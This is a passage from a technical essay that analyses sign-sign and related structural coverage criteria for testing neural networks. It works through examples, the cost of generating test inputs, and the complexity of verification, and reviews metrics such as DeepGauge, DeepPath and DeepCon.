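A test suite with full SS coverage also has full neuron coverage, and the proof is short. Every hidden neuron is the decision neuron in at least one pair. If the suite covers that pair, it contains two inputs for which the neuron has opposite signs, so the neuron is on for one of them. Neuron coverage requires nothing more, at least as Sun and colleagues define it. (They count a pre-activation of zero as on, while DeepXplore requires an output above a threshold.)

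A neuron that is off in every test leaves all of its pairs uncovered. So if a suite SS-covers 90% of the pairs between two layers, at most 10% of the neurons in either layer were off in every test.

Full neuron coverage doesn't guarantee SS coverage, however. In the small network, (0, 1) turns on A₁, A₃, B₁ and B₃, and (0, −1) turns on A₂, B₂ and B₃. Together, these tests give full neuron coverage of the hidden layers. But all three neurons in the first hidden layer switch on or off between the tests, so the tests don't SS-cover any pair between the two hidden layers.

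Sun and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable value function, SV and VV coverage imply some extensions of neuron coverage, such as a criterion that requires each neuron to exceed its highest output on the training data. They do this by building the older criterion's target into the decision neuron's value function, and the proofs don't depend on the condition neuron. The proofs show that the new criteria are at least as demanding as the older ones, but not that they detect the condition neuron's influence on the decision neuron.

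### From single neurons to sets of neurons

The 2019 definitions apply to sets of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features. A pair of single neurons is the special case where each set has one member. The tester chooses the sets, and they may overlap. A set changes sign only if every neuron in it changes sign, and keeps its sign only if none does, so a set in which only some neurons change sign does neither.

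Sign-sign (SS) coverage requires every neuron in the condition set to change sign, every other neuron in that layer to keep its sign, and every neuron in the decision set to change sign. Value-sign (VS) coverage requires the values of the condition set to change significantly while every neuron in that layer keeps its sign.

Sets suit machine learning software, which stores neurons in large blocks of numbers. They also suit convolutional networks, in which each layer consists of feature maps, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* applies the criteria to feature maps in order to handle large networks. Testers have to choose which sets to use, because a layer of just 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ − 1 non-empty sets.

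A smaller condition set makes the test more informative, but leaves more neurons outside the set that could be the real cause of the decision neuron's change. If the set is the whole layer, the layer must have caused the change, but the tester already knew that because the decision neuron has no other source of input.

### Splitting the change into contributions

A pre-activation is a weighted sum, so a change in it splits exactly into contributions from the neurons of the previous layer. The bias is the same for both inputs and cancels out. If Δ stands for the value at the second input minus the value at the first, then for decision neuron *j*

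$$\Delta u_j = \sum_h w_{h,j}\,\Delta v_h$$

In the SS example, A₁'s output falls from 0.4 to 0. Its weight into B₁ is 2, so it contributes −0.8 to the change in B₁. A₂'s output rises from 0 to 2 and its weight is −7, so it contributes −14. A₃ outputs zero both times and contributes nothing. A₂ therefore accounts for almost 95% of the total fall of 14.8.

If only A₁ had changed, B₁ would have gone from 0.8 to exactly 0, which counts as on, so it wouldn't have switched. If only A₂ had changed, B₁ would have gone to −13.2 and switched off. The criterion attributes the switch to A₁, but the test didn't isolate A₁'s influence as it was supposed to, because A₂'s output changed between the two inputs even though its sign stayed the same.

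The paper's other three examples are worse, because in each one the decision neuron moved in the opposite direction to the push from the condition neuron or set.

| Criterion | Condition | Decision | Inputs | Decision's pre-activation | Contribution of the condition | Contribution of the rest of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | A₁ | B₁ | (0.1, 0), (0, −1) | 0.8 to −14 | −0.8 | −14 |
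| VS | A₁ and A₂ | B₃ | (0, 1), (0.1, 0.1) | 8 to −0.5 | +0.5 | −9 |
| SV | A₁ | B₂ | (0, −1), (0.1, −0.1) | 12 to 2.1 | +0.9 | −10.8 |
| VV | A₁ | B₃ | (0, 1), (0.1, 0.5) | 8 to 2.7 | +0.1 | −5.4 |

In the SV example, A₁ switches on and raises B₂ by 0.9, while A₂'s output drops from 2 to 0.2 and lowers B₂ by 10.8. Sun and colleagues nevertheless say SV coverage shows that "independently modifying" the sign of one condition changes the decision. In the VV example, they count the two inputs as covering B₃ with each of the three neurons in the first hidden layer. A₃ causes the fall in B₃, A₁ slightly opposes it, and A₂ is off for both inputs and has no effect.

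### Is the example a fluke?

The SS example depends on how exact zeros are classified. Under the more common rule, which counts zero as off, A₂ switches on between the two inputs, so the inputs don't cover the pair. The VS example has the same problem, because A₃ falls to exactly zero.

Replacing (0.1, 0) with (0.1, −0.01) avoids the zeros. The outputs of A₁ and A₂ are then 0.39 and 0.02, and B₁ starts at 0.64. In the change to (0, −1), A₁ contributes −0.78 and A₂ contributes −13.86. Either contribution alone would have switched B₁ off. A₁ can therefore switch B₁ here, but the test doesn't separate its effect from that of A₂.

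In this network, if the test avoids exact zeros, A₁ is always responsible when the decision neuron changes sign. A₁ can switch while the other two neurons keep their signs only when exactly one of those two is on. The biases are zero, so without A₁ the decision neuron's sign would depend only on the weight from that one neuron. If the sign differs when A₁ is on, A₁ must have caused the difference.

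A single bias can remove this guarantee. Suppose the second hidden layer has a fourth neuron, B₄, with the pre-activation a₁ + a₂ − 1. This is −0.59 at (0.1, −0.01) and 1 at (0, −1), so B₄ switches on and the two inputs SS-cover the pair A₁ and B₄. But A₁ switches off, which lowers B₄'s pre-activation by 0.39, and B₄ switches on only because A₂ raises that pre-activation by 1.98.

A neuron's sign can change without changing its output. When the input moves from (0, −1) to (0.05, −0.2), A₁'s pre-activation rises from −1 to 0, which Sun and colleagues count as switching on, while A₂ stays on and A₃ stays off. B₄ falls from 1 to −0.6. The two inputs therefore SS-cover A₁ and B₄, although A₁ outputs zero for both. The more common rule, which counts zero as off, would exclude this case but not one in which A₁ ends at 0.001. A ReLU neuron's output grows gradually from zero, so its effect on the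 next layer depends on how far the output moves, not on whether the neuron switches.

Other neurons are likely to matter more in larger layers. Suppose 30 of them stay on, each changes about as much as the condition neuron, and all the weights have similar sizes and random signs. Their contributions will partly cancel, but their sum will typically be about √30, or 5.5, times the condition neuron's contribution.

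Sun and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2018 paper that they chose the inputs as easy numbers for explanation and that their algorithms find much better ones. The algorithms look for a second input as close as possible to the first, which should reduce the changes in the other neurons but may also reduce the change in the condition neuron. For SS coverage, the algorithms still constrain the other neurons only by sign. The better inputs may well isolate a neuron more often, but SS coverage doesn't check whether they do.

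### Related objections

Nobody seems to have published this objection or an answer to it, although several papers come close. The claim of independence also appears outside the original paper. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the other neurons must keep their signs so that the change is independent, and the overview of structural coverage metrics describes each condition neuron as independently affecting the decision. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), which documents the tool DeepConcolic, describes SS coverage more modestly, as a search for combinations of activations in successive layers. This description is easier to defend because it doesn't mention influence.

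*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) comes closest to the objection. It points out that SS coverage can't catch all interactions between successive layers because neurons output continuous values. That criticism is about what SS coverage misses, but the arithmetic above shows that it can also indicate an influence that wasn't there. Sekhon and Fleming object that criteria of this kind ignore a neuron's context in its own layer, including the combinations of outputs there. In the SS example, that context was A₂'s output. Sekhon and Fleming don't conclude, however, that a test might attribute an influence to the wrong neuron.

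Other critics doubt the whole approach, and their criticisms would apply even if SS coverage isolated neurons perfectly. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that a condition in a program describes a situation somebody had in mind, but nobody can dictate what a single neuron means, and people can only try to work it out afterwards. It concludes that criteria based on neurons are less likely to be of direct benefit. Li and Ma (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, question whether the faults that such testing finds have much to do with coverage.

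### Holding outputs fixed

*MC/DC coverage assumptions* (Daniels, 2018) quotes a definition of MC/DC that lets the tester hold fixed either all other conditions or only those that could affect the outcome.

A neuron that stays on may still change its output a great deal, which can affect the next layer, whereas a program condition that stays true gives the decision the same value both times. Only a neuron that stays off is certain to have the same output both times, because that output is zero. A closer translation of MC/DC would therefore fix the other neurons' outputs as well as their signs. The second option in the definition would still allow a neuron to vary freely if its weight into the decision neuron is zero.

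Some pairs of inputs to the small network meet this stricter requirement. This table shows the outputs of the first hidden layer and the pre-activations of the second for one such pair.

| Input | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| (0, −0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −3.3 | +1.1 |

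B₁ starts at 0.8, as it did in the SS example, and switches off. This time A₁ is the only neuron in its layer whose output changes, because A₂ depends only on x₂, which stays the same, and A₃ stays off. A₁ must therefore be the cause. The same two inputs show that A₁ can switch B₃ on, and that it lowers B₂ without switching it.

If the inputs may be negative, such tests exist for all nine pairs of neurons between the two hidden layers. For instance, the inputs (0.5, −1) and (0.225, 0.1) isolate A₂'s effect on B₁. A₁ outputs 1 both times and A₃ stays off, while A₂'s output falls from 2 to 0 and B₁ rises from −12 to 2.

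With the other outputs fixed, all but one of the terms in the sum disappear:

$$\Delta u_j = w_{i,j}\,\Delta v_i$$

The direct effect of condition neuron *i* on the next pre-activation is its weight times the change in its output. In the table, the changes in B₁, B₂ and B₃ are −1.1 times A₁'s weights of 2, 3 and −1. A tester who can read the weights can therefore calculate the size of this effect without a test. Effects beyond the next layer are harder to calculate because they travel through many neurons at once. A test also shows that there are real inputs for which the effect is large enough to switch the decision neuron while everything else in the layer stays the same.

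### Why such inputs are hard to find

Each other neuron that stays on adds an equation that the two inputs must satisfy. In the first hidden layer of a digit classifier, many input pairs still seem possible because there are 784 pixels to adjust and fewer than a hundred neurons to hold fixed, although the neurons that are off must also stay off.

Isolating a neuron in a deeper layer can be impossible. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, so the 63 neurons in the last of these layers all receive the same 22 numbers. Suppose a tester wants to isolate one of the 63, and 22 of the other 62 are on. Holding the outputs of those 22 neurons fixed gives 22 equations for the 22 numbers. Unless the weights make some of these equations redundant, they have only one solution, so all 22 numbers must be the same for both inputs. The neuron the tester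 wants to change depends only on those numbers, so it can't change either.

Sun and colleagues report SS coverage of 99.7% for this network. Such a high score is possible because a neuron can keep its sign over a range of values, so each neuron that stays on only has to satisfy an inequality. The 22 numbers can then vary and the condition neuron can switch, but the other neurons' outputs can vary too.

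## The cost of finding two inputs for every neuron pair

SS coverage requires two inputs for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, so the work of testing a network depends on how many of these pairs it has and how hard it is to find the inputs for each one.

### Counting the pairs

If layer *k* has *sₖ* neurons, the number of pairs is each layer's width times the next layer's width, added up over the network:

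$$\sum_{k} s_{k-1}\, s_k$$

Sun and colleagues start this sum at the input layer. But a pixel value is never negative, so a pixel can't change sign, and only the pairs after the input layer can be targets for SS coverage. The largest of their digit classifiers has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons and ten outputs, which gives

$$76\cdot55 + 55\cdot74 + 74\cdot98 + 98\cdot75 + 75\cdot10 = 23{,}602$$

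Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of neuron pairs. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons form 16.8 million pairs with one neuron from each layer, about twice as many as the pairs within a single layer.

### Searching with a linear program

Sun and colleagues generate most of their tests by concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". It alternates between running the network on an actual input and solving a set of constraints to get the next input. For SS coverage, the search in Sun and colleagues' concolic-testing paper works as follows:

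1. Choose a pair that the tests don't cover yet, and a starting input from the test suite. The program prefers cases where the condition neuron's pre-activation is close to zero, because a small change can then switch it.
2. Run the network on the starting input and record which neurons are on and off, up to and including the condition neuron's layer.
3. Turn this pattern into linear constraints, but reverse the sign of the condition neuron. Add a constraint that reverses the sign of the decision neuron. The other neurons in the decision neuron's layer, and all later layers, may do anything.
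4. Solve a linear program for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest change, measured by the largest change to any pixel.
5. If there is a solution close enough to the original image, add it to the test suite. Otherwise try again, until the search has used up its budget for the pair.

Step 3 works because ReLU is linear once we know whether the neuron is on or off. A neuron that must be on gives the constraints *u* ≥ 0 and *v* = *u*, and one that must be off gives *u* < 0 and *v* = 0. Each *u* is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so every constraint is linear in the pixel values.

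The programs are small. In a network with hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons, Sun and colleagues report 864 variables and 3,294 constraints for the first two hidden layers. The variables match the 784 pixels, the 78 neurons in the condition neuron's layer, the decision neuron and one variable for the size of the change. The constraints match four per pixel and two per neuron. Each deeper layer adds only its own neurons, so the program's size grows linearly with depth. Solving one program on a laptop took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on average, and programs for deeper layers generally took longer.

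### What a failed program rules out

This method is sure to find a suitable pair of inputs only when one exists for the activation pattern that the program starts from. Sun and colleagues make the broader claim that it finds a pair as long as one exists.

Their small network with two inputs shows why. Suppose a tester wants to cover the pair A₁ and B₁, starting from (0, 1), where A₁ and A₃ are on, A₂ is off and B₁ is on. The program has to find an input that switches A₁ and B₁ off without switching A₂ or A₃. With A₁ and A₂ both off, B₁'s pre-activation equals A₃'s output, which can't be negative, so B₁ stays on and the program has no solution. But if the tester starts from (0.1, −0.01), where A₂ is on and A₃ is off, the input (0, −1) is a solution.

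A failure means even less for deeper layers. SS coverage lets neurons in the layers before the condition neuron switch freely, but the program holds all their signs fixed. It can therefore miss a suitable partner for the starting input if that partner has a different sign pattern in an earlier layer.

To be certain that no two inputs cover a pair, a tester would have to rule out every combination of patterns. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this approach, called case-splitting, for checking other properties of networks. Each ReLU is either on or off, so *n* ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ linear programs. SS coverage involves two runs of the network, and the largest digit classifier has 378 hidden neurons in each run.

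Katz and colleagues' verifier *Reluplex* (2017) avoids much of this work. It first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLU constraints and uses the result to bound each neuron's value. The bounds often show that a ReLU can only be on or only be off, and the verifier splits the remaining ReLUs into on and off cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

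They also showed that no such method is likely to be fast in every case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This means a solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. To show that solutions are easy to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they hadn't shown that the input could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which takes one bit per ReLU, and solve the linear program that remains.

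To show that the problem is hard, both proofs build a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each containing three alternatives. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

This equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The results for all the clauses add up to the number of clauses exactly when the values solve the puzzle. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values such as 0.4, which the original construction didn't do properly.

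Searching for two inputs is the same kind of problem, because two copies of a network side by side form one larger network. Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether a test suite exists that meets a requirement is NP-complete for a family of requirements that includes SS coverage. Checking whether a given suite meets the requirement takes only polynomial time.

Later work has looked for restrictions that make the problem easier, mostly without success. Sälzer and Lange found that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that even in ReLU networks only four neurons wide, proving that every allowed input gives an acceptable output is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions about whether something holds in every case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence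 that the problem remains hard with few inputs, and proves that even approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

The problem does get easier with few ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange's method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs, and with none the question becomes a single linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out.

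These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for trained networks. But when the search fails to cover a pair, a tester usually can't tell whether suitable inputs exist.

### Searching with gradients

The linear program doesn't work for activation functions such as the sigmoid and is too slow for networks with millions of neurons. For these cases, Sun and colleagues use a search based on gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to a change in each pixel.

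The search takes an image from the dataset and makes an altered copy. If too many other neurons in the condition neuron's layer have switched, it moves the copy back towards the original. Otherwise it moves the copy further away. It adjusts its step size and stops when the two images cover the pair. If they don't cover it within a set number of steps, the search moves on to another image.

This search can only find a partner input on its path, so a failure doesn't rule out any activation pattern. It also uses the gradient of the network's output, not of the two neurons in the pair, so it isn't aimed at switching them.

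The altered copy is made with the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial examples. Because the search starts with an adversarial attack, it may find adversarial examples whatever criterion it is meant to satisfy.

### Coverage on ten digit classifiers

Sun and colleagues tested the linear-program method on ten randomly designed MNIST networks, each at least 97% accurate. The adversarial share is the percentage of test pairs whose two images the network labels differently. The pair counts follow from the layer widths and include the ten outputs.

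| Hidden layers | Pairs | SS coverage | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67-22-63 | 3,490 | 99.7% | 18.9% |
| 87-33-62 | 5,537 | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 97-83-32 | 11,027 | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| 49-61-90-21-48 | 11,857 | 89.1% | 11.4% |
| 78-62-73-47 | 13,263 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| 59-94-56-45 | 13,780 | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| 72-61-70-77 | 14,822 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| 33-95-67-43-76 | 16,409 | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| 65-99-87-23-31 | 18,072 | 98.4% | 7.1% |
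| 76-55-74-98-75 | 23,602 | 86.7% | 5.8% |

The three networks below 90% all have five hidden layers, but a fourth network with five hidden layers reached 98.4%. Sun and colleagues found that pairs in deeper layers can be harder to cover, and recommend using more starting images for them. This makes sense because a program for a deeper pair fixes the signs of more neurons, so it searches a smaller part of the input space. Some of the missing pairs may be impossible to cover, but the results don't show how many.

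Most of the adversarial examples came from pairs in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues treat high coverage combined with a low adversarial share as a sign of a robust network. The last network in the table is hard to rank by that standard because it has both the lowest adversarial share and the lowest coverage.

### Larger networks and a very different result

Sun and colleagues used the gradient search on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. SS coverage exceeded 90%, and 84.36% of the tests were adversarial examples. Pairs whose decision neuron was in a deeper layer led to adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image.

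Sun and colleagues also tried VGG16, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. Two of its consecutive layers have 4,096 neurons each, which gives 16.8 million pairs between those layers alone. They drew 2,000 random pairs in which the condition was an arbitrary set of neurons. When they limited the sets to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the layer, the adversarial shares were 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6%, respectively. Smaller sets led to adversarial examples with smaller changes, though about half of the pixels changed in every case. The search can therefore produce tests for a network of this size, but 2,000 sampled pairs can't show what coverage a full test suite would reach.

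For the same criterion, the concolic-testing experiments produced a far smaller share of adversarial tests, 0.02% on MNIST and 0.36% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues started from 1,000 images, tested only some of the neurons, and counted a test as adversarial only if no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried minimising the number of changed pixels instead of the largest change, but left that search out for SS coverage because it was too slow.

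The two CIFAR-10 results, 0.36% and 84.36%, differ by a factor of more than 200. The networks and the selection of neurons may explain some of the gap, but the search methods probably explain much of it, since one looks for the smallest change that covers a pair and the other starts from an adversarial attack. A high share of adversarial inputs is therefore poor evidence that covering neuron pairs is what exposes a network's errors.

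### How long full coverage would take

One program for each of the 23,602 neuron pairs in the 76-55-74-98-75 network would take about 4 hours and 45 minutes in total. This comes from multiplying the number of pairs in each part of the network by Sun and colleagues' average time for that part, then adding the results to get 17,109 seconds.

The pairs that fail could take much longer. At 86.7% coverage, about 3,100 pairs remain. Trying 1,000 starting images for each, at 0.75 seconds per program, would take 27 days and might still leave some pairs uncovered.

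Two layers of 4,096 neurons each have 16.8 million neuron pairs, so solving one program per pair at one second each would take 194 days. One second is optimistic, because the constraints for a single layer of this size with 4,096 inputs contain 16.8 million weights, compared with about 61,000 for the first layer of the 78-62-73-47 network.

When a condition neuron switches, many decision neurons may switch with it, so one test can cover many pairs. The programs for different pairs are also independent, so a tester can save time by running them on many computers at once. But the number of pairs still grows with the square of the width.

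Sun and colleagues suggest testing each decision neuron with only the ten condition neurons whose weights are largest in magnitude, because these are likely to have the most influence. This leaves 3,120 of the 23,602 pairs in the largest digit classifier. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, it leaves 40,960 pairs, which would take about 11 hours at one second each. With this limit, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the width of the layers.

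On the ten digit classifiers, the shortcut gave similar coverage and adversarial shares. Sun and colleagues take this as support for the shortcut, but it also raises a doubt about SS coverage. If the condition neuron usually caused the decision neuron to switch, pairs with large weights should be easier to cover than pairs with small ones. Most of the networks were too close to full coverage to show a difference, but three were not. We would expect similar scores if other neurons in the layer often cause the switch, as they do in Sun and colleagues' small example.

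Weight size is also an imperfect guide to influence, because a neuron with a large weight contributes little if its output hardly changes.

### Measuring an existing test suite

A tester may only want to know the SS coverage of existing tests. This is difficult because two tests are useful only if exactly one neuron in a layer differs between them.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes unlikely as layers get wider. Suppose each of *n* neurons switches between two tests with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one switches is

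$$n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With 64 neurons and *p* = 0.1, this chance is about 0.8%. A suite of 10,000 tests contains 50 million pairs, so about 400,000 would qualify. With 4,096 neurons, even *p* = 0.01 gives a chance of only about 5 in 10¹⁷, and a suite of 10,000 tests would almost certainly contain no such pair. Neurons aren't actually independent, and pairs of near-duplicate images would qualify more often, but ordinary test sets contain few of those.

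Experiments with natural images support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues measured their ten narrow networks on the 10,000 MNIST validation images, and SS coverage was not far above 30% on any of them. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with images of the digit zero alone. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* reports SS coverage between 5.77% and 44.17% for five networks on their standard test sets, after grouping neurons into larger units. On sets of 800 MNIST images, SS coverage of another network was 0%, even when the images included all ten digits.

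The calculation itself is cheaper than the literature suggests. Ren and colleagues put the time at

$$|S| \times (|S| - 1) \times m^2$$

where |S| is the number of tests and *m* the number of neurons, and they left SS coverage out of their study of language models partly because of its cost. For 10,000 tests and two layers of 4,096 neurons, the formula gives almost 7 quadrillion steps.

But the factor *m*² is unnecessary. The tester can count how many neurons differ between two tests in one pass over the layer, and only needs to look at the next layer if exactly one differs. A processor can also compare 64 on/off states at once, so comparing all 50 million pairs of tests on a layer of 4,096 neurons needs about 3.2 billion steps and takes seconds.

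The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the number of tests. A million tests make 500 billion pairs. The tester can avoid comparing them all by using a hash table, which finds a stored item without searching through the others:

1. Store each test's activation pattern for the condition layer in the table. With each distinct pattern, record which neurons in the next layer were on in at least one test and which were off in at least one test.
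2. For each stored pattern, flip one neuron at a time and look up the result.
3. If the flipped pattern is in the table, the flipped neuron is the condition neuron. The tests cover its pair with every decision neuron that was on for one of the two patterns and off for the other.

This takes at most one lookup per test and neuron, or about 4 billion for a million tests and 4,096 neurons. Tests that share a pattern don't have to be compared one by one. Measuring SS coverage is therefore practical even for wide layers, but the score is likely to be close to zero on natural inputs.

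### When a neuron can't change alone

The stricter requirement, which holds the other outputs in the layer fixed, is easy to add to the linear program. For each other neuron that is on, the constraint *u* ≥ 0 becomes an equation that sets *u* to its value at the starting input. But these equations may prevent the condition neuron from changing, as in the last hidden layer of the 67-22-63 network.

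Let *d* be the change in the values that feed the layer, and let *W* be a matrix with one row of weights for each other neuron that is on. To move neuron *i* alone, the tester needs a change for which

$$W d = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_i \cdot d \neq 0$$

where *wᵢ* contains the weights of neuron *i*. The first condition keeps the other active neurons' outputs fixed, and the second makes neuron *i* change.

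Suppose 4,096 values feed the layer and 4,096 of the other neurons are on. If those neurons' rows of weights are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then *Wd* = 0 only when *d* = 0, so neuron *i* can't change.

How often this happens depends on the widths of the layers. If a layer of 16,384 neurons receives 4,096 values and half its neurons are on, there are about twice as many equations as unknowns. A layer of 4,096 neurons with half of them on has only about 2,000 equations, so the values it receives can still vary in some ways. But those values come from earlier layers and can't vary independently. In an image classifier with 784 pixels, 784 independent equations are enough to fix the whole image, however wide the layer is, as long as the earlier layers keep their activation pattern. With a sigmoid activation function, no neuron is ever completely off, so each of the other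 neurons in the layer adds an equation.

A compromise is to let each of the other outputs change slightly. The constraints stay linear, and the tester can calculate the largest total effect these changes could have on the decision neuron. In a wide layer, though, thousands of small changes may add up to more than the condition neuron's own contribution.

### Grouping neurons into feature maps

Testing pairs of feature maps instead of pairs of neurons also reduces the number of targets in a convolutional network, where neurons are already grouped into maps. One of Sun and colleagues' digit classifiers has 20 maps in its first convolutional layer and 40 in its second. Each second-layer map has 64 neurons, and each neuron receives 25 values from a shrunken version of every first-layer map. That makes 1.28 million connections between values and neurons, but only 800 pairs of maps.

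Sun and colleagues chose which neurons to test by picking two of the 800 pairs of maps. They tested pairs of individual neurons within those two and reached 99.7% SS coverage for both. This keeps each test specific to one condition neuron but leaves the other 798 pairs of maps untested.

The overview of structural coverage metrics treats whole maps as the conditions and decisions instead. This leaves fewer targets but doesn't make each one easier to reach. The classifier's first layer has 11,520 neurons, 576 in each map, so under Sun and colleagues' definition for sets, two images would have to switch all 576 neurons in one map and none of the other 10,944.

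A tester can make this less strict by summarising each map in one number, such as its average, and treating the map as a single neuron. But the average may stay the same when a pattern moves within the image, even though many neurons in the map have switched and the next layer may respond differently. With either approach, a successful test doesn't identify which of the map's neurons affected the next layer.

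## Triples, patterns and paths of neurons

The DeepCT criteria combine neurons within a layer, and SS coverage links one layer to the next. In 2019 Sekhon and Fleming proposed doing both at once, because condition neurons affect a decision neuron jointly as well as separately. Their test targets are triples, each with two neurons in one layer and one in the next.

### Two condition neurons and one decision neuron

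Each triple contains three pairs of neurons, and a test suite covers the triple when every pair has taken all four on/off combinations. The tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough, where the first two digits are the condition neurons.

Covering a triple guarantees a weak form of MC/DC. Among the tests in which the second condition neuron is off, the first condition neuron must be on at least once and off at least once, and so must the decision neuron. Two of these tests must then differ in both neurons, because otherwise the decision neuron would have the same state in all of them. But in a layer of 64 neurons, the other 62 may also switch between those two tests, and any of them could be the real cause of the decision neuron's change.

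The number of triples is the number of pairs in the first layer times the width of the next. Layers of 64 and 32 neurons have 2,016 × 32 = 64,512 triples, and two layers of 4,096 have 34 billion. But the 64,512 triples contain only 4,064 different pairs, 2,016 within the first layer and 2,048 between the layers. A suite that covers all these pairs covers every triple. The criterion therefore adds pairs across layers to DeepCT's pairs but doesn't require any particular state of three neurons at once.

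Sekhon and Fleming measured triple coverage on three LeNet digit classifiers. Ten random images covered 8.9% of the triples on average, and 550 generated images covered 31%. On LeNet-1 the generated images covered only 11.6%, because most images turn on all of its neurons, so settings with a neuron off are rare. LeNet-5 had the most triples, 651,720, and updating its coverage took about two seconds.

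Of the 550 tests, 483 (87.8%) made the networks disagree. Sekhon and Fleming contrast this with roughly 10% for earlier criteria. However, they also designed their search to make the networks disagree, as in DeepXplore, so the high share is not evidence that covering triples exposes errors.

### Patterns of the most active neurons

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) avoids on/off thresholds by ranking the neurons in each layer by output. An input's top-*k* pattern lists the *k* neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. One of the paper's measures is the share of neurons that are in their layer's top *k* for at least one test. Another is the number of different patterns that the test suite produces.

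A top-1 pattern contains one neuron from each layer. Hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons therefore allow 64 × 32 × 64 = 131,072 patterns, and *k* = 2 allows about 2 billion. Each test produces exactly one pattern, so a suite cannot cover more patterns than it has tests.

On small networks, the number of patterns can distinguish between inputs. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced 76 top-1 patterns on LeNet-1 and 1,136 on LeNet-5. On two large ImageNet classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even at *k* = 1, because these networks have so many layers that almost any two images differ in the most active neuron of at least one layer. Ma and colleagues suggest that covering more patterns gives a higher chance of finding defects, but on these networks almost any new image would add a pattern.

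### Paths through several layers

The tool DeepPath introduced path-driven coverage, in which a path consists of one neuron from each of *k* consecutive layers. In the version that Ren and colleagues analyse, the suite must produce every on/off state of every path. For *L* layers with *nⱼ* neurons in layer *j*, the number of states is

$$2^k \sum_{i=1}^{L-k+1}\;\prod_{j=i}^{i+k-1} n_j$$

Three layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons have 131,072 three-neuron paths, and each path has eight states, which makes 1,048,576 states in total. Three layers of 4,096 neurons have 69 billion paths. As with t-way coverage, this growth is exponential only if *k* grows too, although Ren and colleagues class it as exponential.

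The criterion is less demanding than it looks from its large number of targets. Every test puts every path into one of its states, so a single test covers 131,072 targets. If a tester could set neurons at will, eight tests would be enough for three layers, one for each combination of whole layers turned on or off. This works because a path never contains two neurons from the same layer, so the criterion never requires two such neurons to differ.

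Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, object that DeepPath's paths follow the network's connections and have no known meaning. A path may run through connections whose weights are close to zero, so its neurons hardly affect one another. The remaining criteria in this family try to exclude such neurons.

### Contributions instead of outputs

*DeepCon* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2021) proposed covering the connections between neurons. A neuron's contribution to a neuron in the next layer is its output times the weight between them.

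In their example, three neurons with outputs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 feed an output neuron through weights of 0.5, 1.3 and 1, so they contribute 0.2, 0.26 and 0.3. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 would count the first neuron as active and the second as inactive, although the second contributes more.

DeepCon leaves out contributions that are exactly zero and rescales the rest for each receiving neuron, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Here the contributions become 0, 0.6 and 1. A connection is active if its rescaled contribution exceeds a threshold and the receiving neuron is also active. The calculation starts from the output neuron with the highest score and works back to the input. Coverage is the share of connections that have been active in at least one test.

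This gives one target per connection, or 4,096 between hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons. DeepCon can still measure the 125.9 million connections in VGG-19 because the work is similar to running the network.

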